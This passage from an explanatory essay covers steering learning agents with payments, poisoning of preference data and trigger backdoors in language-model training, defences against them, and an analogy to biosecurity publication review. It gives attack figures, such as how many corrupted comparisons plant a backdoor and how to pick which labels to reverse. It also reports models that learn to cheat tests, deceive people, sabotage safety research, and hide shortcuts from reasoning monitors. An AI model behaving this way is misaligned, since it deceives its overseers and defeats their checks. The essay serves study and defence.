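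This assumption is enough to predict what happens in the stag hunt. Suppose the promise of 3.1 stays open and each agent's total regret is at most $\sqrt{T}$ points. An agent loses at least 0.1 each time it picks hare instead of stag, so it can pick hare at most $10\sqrt{T}$ times, which is 1,000 times in 10,000 rounds or 10,000 times in a million. The payer owes 3.1 only when the two agents choose differently, which happens in at most 2,000 of the 10,000 rounds or 20,000 of the million. The total bill may keep growing, but its maximum average per round falls from 0.62 over 10,000 rounds to 0.062 over a million. A more generous promise can cost less. If a lone stag gets 4, each choice of hare loses a full point, the agents learn to avoid it sooner, and the limit on the bill for 10,000 rounds drops from 6,200 to 800.

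Zhang, Farina and colleagues proved which budgets are enough, in general, for a payer who knows the game to steer the agents to a chosen equilibrium in which no agent randomises.

| Limit on the payments | Can the payer steer the agents? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, to any outcome, by paying for it |
| A fixed total, however large | Not in every game, if play goes on long enough |
| A total that may grow, while the average per round shrinks to zero | Yes |
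| The same, plus a fixed cap on each payment | Yes in one-shot games, and in games with several moves if the payer sees the agents' full strategies |
| The same cap, when the payer sees only the moves actually made | Not in every game with several moves |

The proof about fixed budgets uses agents that leave the wrong equilibrium only when the current offers make staying unprofitable. They then choose an action that costs the payer more than half a point. When the money runs out, they go back to the wrong equilibrium. These agents still count as no-regret learners, so no guarantee can cover all such learners on a fixed budget. This is a worst case, and many real algorithms that had settled on stag would probably stay there after the payments stopped.

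Caps on payments cause problems when play rarely reaches the only point where the payer can reward a switch to stag without also paying agents that already comply. The promised payment must then be large to have any influence. In the example that Zhang, Farina and colleagues construct, it must grow with the number of players.

The method for one-shot games is simple. With payoffs scaled so that an agent can earn at most 1 in the game itself, the payer gives a small bonus $\alpha$ to an agent that complies, and $1+\alpha$ to one that complies while another agent does not. The bonus is necessary because at some equilibria an agent would otherwise do equally well by switching. If regret over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt{T}$, both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink at least as fast as $T^{-1/4}$. This guaranteed rate is slow, since cutting both bounds tenfold takes 10,000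 times as many rounds.

Steering agents to an equilibrium in which they randomise also requires private recommendations. To prove this, Zhang, Farina and colleagues use an example with a payer who wants to minimise the agents' welfare. Two agents each gain a point if their choices match and lose one if they don't, and the payer wants them to choose at random and break even. In a footnote, the researchers explain how to rebuild the example with a benevolent payer. Once the payer can send recommendations, the method works for either kind of payer.

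Payments that shrink to nothing on average may not be enough to steer players to an outcome that is not an equilibrium. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) shows that such payments cannot secure every combination of choices, even when the payer also controls what information the players get. The paper derives a minimum that the payer must spend per round, much like the 4 points for keeping one agent on stag and the other on hare.

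### Finding out what the agents want

In practice, an outsider would seldom know the agents' earnings table. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* removes that requirement. A no-regret learner whose past choices turned out well can ignore a new offer for a long time without building up regret. The outsider therefore can't rely on raising the payment for an action until the agent takes it, as the parents in Zhang and Parkes's simulation did with their child.

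The payer can learn an agent's private preferences from her own payments by lowering the payment for the action the agent has just chosen and raising it for the others in each round. Suppose an agent privately values action A at 0.3 more than action B. Payments drift towards the point where the agent has no reason to prefer either action, and over many rounds the average payment for B exceeds the average for A by about 0.3.

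With several agents, the payer uses private signals to tell all but one what to do, pays them well for obeying, and measures the remaining agent. She repeats this for every agent and every combination of the others' choices. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents, and 20 agents with two actions each have more than a million. Zhang and colleagues prove that any method for learning the whole game needs a number of rounds that grows roughly in line with the number of combinations. The minimum total payment grows in proportion to the minimum number of rounds.

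Once the payer knows the game well enough, she starts steering the agents. Her goal can be any function of the agents' choices, minus what she pays. As the number of rounds $T$ grows, her average result approaches the best that any method could guarantee against no-regret learners, with a shortfall that shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$. These results are theorems about idealised learners, and they require her to observe the agents' choices, send signals that the agents learn to use, and offer up to twice the most that an agent can earn in the game itself.

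Engineers have developed a related approach for electricity, traffic and data markets. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a planner sets a price for each agent and may charge as well as pay, which an outsider usually cannot do. If each further unit of power a household saves costs it more than the last, and the cost of one more unit reaches 3 at the level the planner wants, a payment of 3 per unit makes the household stop there. The planner does not know these costs, so she alternates between random prices, which she uses to learn them, and the price calculated from her current estimate. The random trials become rarer over time.

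"No-regret" in that title means that the planner's average loss, compared with that of a fully informed planner, shrinks to zero over time. The squared error in her estimate falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$. The proof assumes that the agents settle immediately into a unique equilibrium after every price change and that their costs follow a formula of a known type. In simulations with three agents, the errors fell at the predicted rates. When Vasileiou and colleagues gave the planner the wrong type of formula, her prices settled near the right ones but never reached them. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) also combines learning agents' preferences with steering them, in games whose state changes over time.

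*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) studies agents that each plan a whole sequence of actions, like the courier agent. It assumes the payer already knows every agent's decision problem and leaves the adaptive version to future work. In its test, two simulated robots on a grid earned 10 for reaching a flag and 8 for reaching a less desired goal, and the payer wanted both robots at the less desired goals. The procedure found payments of about 3.2 and 4.4, which gave the payer a net score of 8.94, but from two other starting points it settled on payments that scored only 0.07 and 1.75. The method guarantees only a stationary point, where small adjustments bring no improvement, so the result can be poor.

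Learning through payments can also fail outright. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (Liu, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) considers a payer who meets a stream of different agents without knowing who comes next or how each type responds. In one case, the right payment earns her at least 0.416 a round, and any other payment, however close, earns at most 0.3. Because she can never find the exact payment, her losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the agents respond gradually to changes in payment, or if she knows how each type responds, her average loss shrinks to zero.

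### What the outsider needs

Reward poisoning requires write access to somebody else's system, whereas steering by payment requires money, credibility, a way to make offers, the ability to observe the agents' actions, and many repeated interactions. A company could therefore secure its servers perfectly and still run an agent that a stranger can steer. To protect itself, it would need rules about which offers the agent may accept. Even then, in the stag hunt, one firm's refusal would not help much if the other firm's agent took the landlord's offer, because an agent that plays stag alone earns nothing.

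The same elements appear in ordinary business and regulation, which complicates any case for reviewing the research. Vasileiou and colleagues mention households deciding when to use power and drivers choosing routes. Liu and colleagues mention shopping discounts, insurance contracts and pay for online piecework. Wei and colleagues list electricity pricing as an application of their leader-and-follower framework, and in the next sentence they list an attacker who corrupts a classifier's training data.

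### Tests on language-model agents

Zhang, Farina and colleagues tested their method on a standard game-solving algorithm playing benchmark games such as simplified poker. In most cases, payments capped at 8 or less were enough to bring the players to the exact target. Vasileiou and colleagues used simulated cost functions, and Wei and colleagues used the two robots. None of the three tested language-model agents, so the evidence on those agents concerns the theory's assumptions.

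*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that language models often behaved as no-regret learners when they could see what every action would have earned. Learning is harder for an agent that sees only the result of its own choice. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025), agents built on GPT-4o repeatedly chose routes through a congested network and stayed closer to equilibrium when the prompt listed their regrets. How well agents learn therefore depends partly on what their owners show them. Both studies used models that are now far behind the best.

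It is less clear whether language models respond to payoffs as the theory requires. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which models offered one another contracts, and more deliberation brought their behaviour closer to the theory's predictions. But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) had five commercial models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with every payoff multiplied by the same constant. In theory, this should not change behaviour, but cooperation shifted substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. An outsider could not work out the right payment to promise such agents from the payoff table alone.

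Prompt wording can also change how agents behave when the payoffs stay the same. In the sealed-bid auctions of *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), the best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder. Prompting the models to think about their opponents' beliefs moved bids $0.76 further from that value on average, and giving them a risk-averse persona moved bids $1.51 further from it.

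## Altered rewards in the training of language models

Offering a payment to a language model that has already been trained has unpredictable effects. Changing the rewards used during training steers a model more reliably, because training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many of these rewards come from a reward model trained on preference data.

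### From people's choices to a model's answers

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, divide training with human feedback into four stages. Developers first train the language model on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) so that it answers questions instead of continuing a text. Next they collect preference data on its answers, and then they train a reward model on that data. Finally, a learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model.

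The reward model turns choices into scores through a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{people prefer } y^+ \text{ to } y^-)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and only the gap between two answers' scores matters. Suppose people compare a refusal with a harmful answer 100 times and choose the refusal 90 times. The gap that best fits these choices is ln(90/10), or about 2.2. If an attacker reverses 10 of the 90 choices, the gap falls to about 1.4 and the refusal still scores higher. The attacker would have to reverse more than 40 to make the harmful answer score higher.

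An attacker needs much less data to make the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular unusual phrase, called a trigger. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. Honest raters are unlikely to have used the phrase, so an attacker who supplies 500 of 100,000 comparisons (0.5%) may have supplied all the comparisons that contain it.

A change in scores does not translate directly into a change in behaviour. In the last stage, developers maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, and a number $\beta$ (beta) sets the weight of that penalty. If training found the exact optimum, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ would be

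$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model. Suppose that model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time and the refusal 99%, and that the corrupted reward model scores the harmful answer 2.2 points higher. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by 9, which brings it to about 8%. With $\beta = 0.5$, it multiplies them by 81, which brings it to 45%. The same corrupted reward model can therefore do little damage or a lot, depending on a setting that the attacker does not control.

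Actual training adds another obstacle. The algorithm can only reinforce answers that the model produces, and the attacker cannot write those answers himself.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Rearranging the last formula expresses the reward as $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Developers can put that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model on the comparisons themselves:

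$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

The sum runs over all comparisons, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the same function as before. Training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model. A false comparison now affects the language model directly, so its effect no longer depends on a second training stage.

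Corrupted data can enter either process at several points. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often get example conversations and preferences from third parties and cannot always verify them. An attacker might reverse existing choices, add new comparisons or corrupt the example conversations. Rando and Tramèr add that the risk may grow if developers automatically use feedback from the millions of people who chat with their models. Their own attack enters training twice because they assume that developers reuse the comparison prompts for reinforcement learning.

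### How much data an attacker has to change

Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest rater who wants a trigger that unlocks harmful answers to any request. They used about 42,500 real comparisons and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher.

| Share of comparisons corrupted | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with the trigger |
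|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

About 210 false comparisons were enough to make the reward model favour harmful answers more often than not when the trigger was present. The language model was harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared reliably only when about 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100, were false, though 3% was enough when training ran for twice as long or the attacker targeted a single topic. Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker, even though their simulated developer made no quality checks. Defenders can learn from the middle column that ordinary accuracy tests would miss the attack, but attackers can also learn from these results roughly how much data they need and that reinforcement learning is the main obstacle.

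In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly using direct preference training. In one experiment they changed 3% of the training comparisons so that a trigger would make the model mention a certain brand or political subject. Averaged over four such subjects, mentions rose by less than one percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less in others. A separate attack on 5% of another dataset lowered helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points but honesty scores by at most 12.

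Fu and colleagues also found that the frequency of mentions grew exponentially with the share of corrupted data, and warned that even a small amount could change behaviour dramatically. However, their fitted curve for one brand in Llama 3 8B shows only a small increase at first. It puts mentions at 0.06% of answers with clean data, 0.25% when 1% of the data is corrupt, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Success rates also depended on the trigger, ranging from 5% to 97% across eight triggers at the same 3% share in the same model, so a developer cannot treat any one percentage as a safe threshold.

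Searching the data for known triggers may not be enough either. When Fu and colleagues tied bad behaviour to certain dates, the models also misbehaved for later dates that were not in the training data.

Sanderson and colleagues studied attacks on more than one stage of training, using Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. One attacker used the same trigger at every stage they could reach. Before preference training, corrupting 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse gave this attacker a success rate above 90%. The table shows the results after preference training. Those for preference data alone come from the smallest model.

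| Data the attacker corrupted | Direct preference training | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples only | Success near zero | Success near zero |
| Preference data only | 100% success at 2% of pairs, less below that | No meaningful success at 5% of pairs |
| Both | Near 100% success with 0.5% of refusal examples and at most 1% of pairs | Success with 2% of refusal examples and 5% of pairs |

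Preference training on uncorrupted data appeared to remove the backdoor but only suppressed it. A developer who tested corrupted data at each stage separately would therefore underestimate the danger, and also needs to test corrupted data in several stages at once. An attacker learns that, with access to two stages, splitting a fixed number of corrupted examples between them works better than putting them all in one.

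These results also raise a question about the earlier 5% figure. Rando and Tramèr had, for simplicity, also included their corrupted conversations in fine-tuning. They state that the attack works without this step, but Sanderson and colleagues found that corrupting 5% of the preference data alone was not enough when training used a reward model. The two teams used different models, so the earlier claim may still hold for Llama 2.

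A model can also learn a false preference without acting on it often. In one test in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons favoured answers hostile to AI whenever a trigger appeared. The two models learned to assign such answers a higher probability, but this carried over only partly to the answers they wrote. The worked example suggests why, since an answer can become nine times more likely relative to its rival and still be rare. Both models still improved on an ordinary benchmark, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen progress.

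### When large additions may be needed

These experiments planted narrow, conditional behaviours. An attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour on every prompt may need far more data. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study how many comparisons an attacker must add to bring the trained policy close to a target policy overall. Their problem resembles the one for reward poisoning, with the number of added comparisons as the quantity to minimise.

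For a reward model trained on single questions and answers, they prove that the minimum number of additions is no more than about

$$\frac{1}{0.28}\left(\lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2+2\,\bar n\,\lVert\omega\rVert\right)$$

Here $\bar n$ is the number of honest comparisons, $\lVert\omega\rVert$ is the size of the reward parameters that would produce the target, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters. With 100,000 honest comparisons and the other two quantities set to 1, the formula gives about 720,000 added false comparisons, or about seven for every honest one.

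*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites this work as showing that an attacker needs to add many comparisons, in proportion to the original dataset. That reading is too strong, because the formula gives a sufficient number and does not rule out success with fewer. Nika and colleagues also prove a minimum for direct preference training, but it weakens as the honest dataset grows. For example, if $\lambda$ is 1 and the attacker must exactly hit a target ten units from the starting model, the minimum is $360-\bar n$, where $\bar n$ is the number of honest comparisons. With more than 360 honest comparisons, the minimum is negative and therefore gives a defender no information.

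The same weakness affects the comparison between the two training methods. In the theory, direct preference training becomes harder to attack relative to a reward model as the target moves further from the starting model. Sanderson and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments, where altering 2% of pairs was enough to attack direct training but altering 5% failed with a reward model. These results do not contradict the theory, because the experiments planted a backdoor and the theoretical comparison depends on a minimum that is meaningless when the honest dataset is large.

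Reversing existing choices has different limits. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyses direct preference training for simplified models that weigh a fixed set of features. In these models, each reversed choice shifts the training signal by a fixed amount of at most $2\beta$. If the target requires a total shift of 2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the attacker must reverse at least 10 choices. The attacker may need more if the available shifts point in the wrong directions. The paper also gives conditions under which no attack limited to a given number of reversals can succeed.

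In tiny tests on real data, the attack reversed 7 of 50 choices in one case and 10 of 401 in another, and the researchers chose targets they knew they could reach with that many reversals. Someone with the whole dataset could use the method to pick which choices to reverse. A developer could use the same calculation to rule out some small attacks, though only for a simplified model.

### Defences for preference data

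The attacker's examples may not look suspicious, which would make them hard to filter out. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested a filter that discards examples a model finds hard to learn. The fine-tuning dataset had 10,000 examples, 1% of which taught the model improper refusals. Discarding half of the dataset removed only 48% of the corrupted examples, about as many as discarding at random. The paper found that refusals are easier to learn than ordinary answers, so these examples would not stand out as difficult.

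Training methods designed to tolerate accidental labelling errors may not stop deliberate ones. Fu and colleagues tested their attack against a version of direct preference training that allows for random labelling errors, which reduced the attack's average effect only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. A different training method, less prone to overfitting, reduced it to 22.7.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* limits the damage without trying to identify which labels were flipped. It is by the same researchers as the analysis of reversed choices and also relies on the fixed shift. The size of that shift depends on how different the two answers are, not on which one the label favours. A defender can therefore calculate each comparison's potential effect even if some labels have already been flipped, and then remove the comparisons with the largest potential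 effect or give them less weight.

The defender must first guess an upper limit on the number of comparisons the attacker has reversed. Removing comparisons distorts training even when there has been no attack, and the proven limit on this distortion grows with the number removed. Outright removal works best when the attacker has chosen high-impact comparisons. An attacker who knows about the defence can choose others, but each reversal then has less effect.

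Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break a reward model's internal activity into 16,384 features. People can interpret some of these features, such as one that responds to discriminatory content. They identified 32 features closely related to safety and used them to rank about 102,000 comparisons by how strongly each favours safe behaviour.

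Removing the lowest-ranked 4% of examples raised a small reward model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, while removing 4% at random raised it to 93.0. Removing more gave smaller gains, probably because it also discarded rare but useful examples. Shi and colleagues then used the ranking for an attack, reversing labels that strongly favoured safety. The table compares this with two other ways of choosing which labels to reverse.

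| How they chose the labels | Safety score, 0.5% reversed | Safety score, 5% reversed | Chat score, 5% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the reward model's scores | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

With clean data, the model scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on chat. Reversing about 500 well-chosen labels lowered the safety score more than reversing ten times as many at random, and the chat score did not reveal the damage. To use this method, an attacker would need access to the whole dataset, substantial technical work and the ability to reverse the labels he selects. A hired rater who sees only the comparisons assigned to him meets none of these requirements.

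The defender has what the filtering method requires, and in principle the filter should catch this attack, because reversing a label moves a comparison from the top of the ranking to the bottom. However, the filtering experiments removed poor examples from ordinary data, not examples that an attacker had planted. Shi and colleagues also measured only reward models, which earlier work had found easier to corrupt than the language models trained with them.

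Checking labels does not help against an attack that uses honest labels. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied image generators and made misleading pairs of pictures in which an honest rater would prefer the picture that served the attacker. Their attacks succeeded in up to 96.88% of cases. Detectors based on reward scores found at most 8.6% of the corrupted pairs when allowed to wrongly flag 5% of clean pairs. The attacker must know which publicly available image-recognition component the developer uses, so a developer could make the attack harder by keeping that choice secret. These results do not show whether a similar attack would work on text.

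### Changing rewards to study and correct models

Developers also study how rewards affect a model's behaviour, either by changing the rewards deliberately or by investigating their own mistakes. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) studied programming tasks in which a model could earn rewards by fooling the automatic tests. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks and then trained it on tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, including by deceiving people and sabotaging safety research. Standard safety training improved its behaviour in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

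Anthropic found that developers can counter the problem by closing the loopholes, making safety training more varied, or telling the model during training that the trick is acceptable in that setting. The last method largely stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, although the model went on using the trick. Defenders can learn from this research to treat a loophole in a programming task as a possible source of wider harm. An attacker could also learn that rewarding one narrow kind of cheating might damage a model broadly, but he would need access to the training tasks and would have little control over the form the damage took.

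In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues looked for training whose good effects carry over to other situations. Working with older Claude models, they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training on these texts does not involve a reward for each action, so the study concerns correction through training more broadly.

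When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved but its results in separate audits did not. Developers therefore need audits that differ from the training material, or they may mistake a narrow improvement for a general one. The study tested only beneficial training, though an attacker might infer from it that teaching a model bad principles would change its behavior more broadly than teaching it bad examples.

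*Developing Gemini 4 Argon Responsibly and Safely* (October 2026) reports a mistake that Google made in one training run. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In this run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The result still looked like an improvement because openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%.

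Google cites this accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers who apply such penalties may weaken one of their best ways of detecting misbehaviour. Someone who could alter the rewards might apply the same penalty on purpose to hide what a model was doing. They could estimate the effect from Google's figures, but they would still need access to the training run, and the accident involved no specialised attack method.

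## The 2011–2012 bird flu papers and what journals have done since

Google published its figures on hidden shortcuts even though they could also help someone make a model conceal its behaviour. Editors of life-science journals have faced the same kind of decision since the early 2000s, over findings that could lead to many deaths. They agreed in 2003 that some papers would be too dangerous to publish, but they have almost never rejected one for that reason.

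### The editors' statement and the seven classes

In early 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents reported that they had made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Critics feared that the paper would help someone make smallpox deadlier. That autumn, somebody mailed anthrax to members of Congress and the media, and politicians began to ask whether journals were helping terrorists.

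A group of editors, scientists and officials met in Washington in January 2003 to discuss the publication of sensitive research. They released a statement at a press conference in Denver the following month, as Park reported in *New standards for publication of sensitive research*. The Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) has 32 signatories, including the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Ariella Rosengard, whose 2002 paper comparing smallpox with the vaccine virus had alarmed some readers, also signed it.

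The signatories agreed that some information is too dangerous to publish, but said "we cannot now capture it with lists or definitions". If an editor concludes that a paper's potential harm outweighs its potential benefit to society, the authors should modify it or the journal should not publish it. The signatories also promised to publish enough detail for other scientists to reproduce an experiment. These two promises conflict in the hardest cases, because the details scientists need to check a dangerous result would also let other people repeat it. The statement does not explain how an editor should weigh harm against benefit.

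Later in 2003, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, supplied a list. Its chair was the biologist Gerald Fink, who had also signed the editors' statement. The committee's report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, identified seven classes of "experiments of concern" that someone should review before they begin. As Rappert (2014) sets out in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, they are experiments that would:

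- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change the range of species that a pathogen infects
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

Most of these classes are defined by what an experiment would achieve, not by the researcher's motive. A researcher testing whether a vaccine will keep working may need to run the same experiment as someone who wants to defeat the vaccine.

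The committee also led the US government to set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. The board can advise the government, researchers and journals, but it has no legal power to stop a paper. The first manuscripts it reviewed, in 2005, were about the influenza virus that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918. The board recommended publishing them with extra text explaining the benefits to public health. According to the National Academies, *Science* published its paper with an editorial but without the extra text. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, wrote that officials deserve a hearing but cannot forbid a paper just because they consider its findings sensitive.

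Kennedy based this on a 1985 presidential directive that requires the government to classify federally funded basic research if it wants to control the results. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* describes open publication and classification as the only options under this policy, unless export rules apply. Classification is of little use once researchers have done the work in an open laboratory.

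### Two teams and a request to leave out the details

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. A team led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had obtained a similar result. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Flu researchers often use ferrets because flu in ferrets resembles human flu in some respects. Until these experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could spread through the air among mammals.

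Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Peer reviewers, the journals and the government recognised the risk before publication, and the government asked NSABB for advice. On 20 December 2011, NIH announced that the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

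The board was unanimous. Its members wrote in *Science* that the risk of public harm was unusually high and greater than the benefit of full publication, and they called their advice "unprecedented" for the life sciences. Their article appears among the official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The government passed the advice on to the authors and journals, who were free to ignore it, and began work on a secure way to give the missing details to health officials and researchers who needed them.

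On 20 January 2012, the two teams and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on trying to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals and on working with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. According to Rappert, 40 researchers took part and the pause lasted a year. It took effect without a new law, but it could only prevent further experiments, because the two manuscripts already existed and Fouchier had announced his main result four months earlier.

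In February, 22 people met at the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva and compared the full papers with the shortened versions. They concluded that leaving out the details was not workable for these two papers. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories could see the details, and then keep the information secret among recipients in many countries. The methods were also already widely used, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

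The participants preferred full publication, but only after a review of laboratory safety and a plan for explaining the research to the public. They were not neutral, since some had been directly involved in the work, and WHO had asked them for practical solutions, not for a view on whether such research should happen. But their practical objections are still hard to answer.

### Why the board changed its advice

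NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. The board considered both teams' revised manuscripts and unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature, and it received a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side.

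| Question about Fouchier's paper | The 12 in favour | The 6 against |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse it? | Probably not, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Yes, because the viruses appeared to spread through the air and to be as lethal as the original strain |
| Would it help public health? | It could improve the monitoring of flu viruses and the choice of strains for vaccines | Not much in the near term, because monitoring was too slow and natural viruses might evolve differently |
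| Would withholding it do harm? | Yes, it could damage the cooperation between countries that preparing for a pandemic requires | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of publication were unlikely to arrive soon |

The first disagreement was about a fact. Eighteen experts who had read the same manuscript and heard from its author disagreed about whether it described a virus that was both lethal and airborne. Publication review often depends on such judgements, and a journal editor would usually have to make them with less expert help.

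In the second vote, the board was judging different manuscripts with new information, so the result does not prove that it was wrong in December. The majority still asked Fouchier to keep out of the paper any additional information that would let someone build a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne.

Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, thought the process had been unfair. In a leaked letter, he accused US officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to get a reversal, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). He also complained that the board had only put off the problem until the next manuscript. The dissenters' arguments about the virus do not depend on whether he was right about the officials' motives.

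In April, NIH director Francis Collins announced that he and the health secretary accepted the board's advice. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), he wrote that the findings had clear value for pandemic preparedness and should reach the people who could use them. Kawaoka's paper appeared on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June, according to the timeline from the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council.

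The board's role shrank that same spring. Its original charter had let it review and advise on specific experiments that raised new or difficult problems, but the National Academies report that the April 2012 version removed this power. By 2017, the board could advise on publication only in narrowly defined circumstances, and few researchers knew about it or used it. US policy meanwhile turned towards earlier stages of research, and later included pauses in funding.

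### A licence to publish

Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government. Some Dutch officials wanted to block the paper but had no law that let them do so directly, according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. They turned to export controls, which under European Union rules cover applied life science research but not fundamental research, and treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export.

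Scudellari reported in *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?* that Fouchier at first said he was prepared to publish without an export licence. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He eventually applied for the licence, and the government agreed to grant it in late April 2012, according to KFF Health News' *Dutch Government Grants Export License Allowing Publication Of Controversial H5N1 Study* (2012).

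Erasmus Medical Center then sued to overturn the requirement. A district court ruled for the government in September 2013, and the centre appealed, as Grant reported in *H5N1 Researcher Continues Legal Battle*. In July 2015, the appeal court annulled the ruling on the procedural ground that the lower court should never have heard the case, since the centre had received its licence. It did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether the government could demand a licence for it.

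Koos van der Bruggen, who had helped the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences develop a biosecurity code of conduct, described another problem to The Trench. A paper in a Dutch journal might not formally need a licence, even though readers abroad could see it within minutes. He also recalled that Fouchier had sat on the code's advisory board and had used the code when starting the project. The code encouraged scientists to think about misuse but did not specify whether they should run a particular experiment.

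The Academy recommended a permanent independent commission that scientists could consult when the risks of a project changed. The government declined in October 2014 because it thought its own export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Unlike NSABB, the Dutch authorities had legal power, but the paper still appeared.

### How many papers journals have flagged or refused

Rappert collected the few available counts from journals and from the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder. The table also includes the manuscripts that NSABB reviewed.

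| Source of the count | Total submissions | Flagged or sent for security review | Refused on security grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
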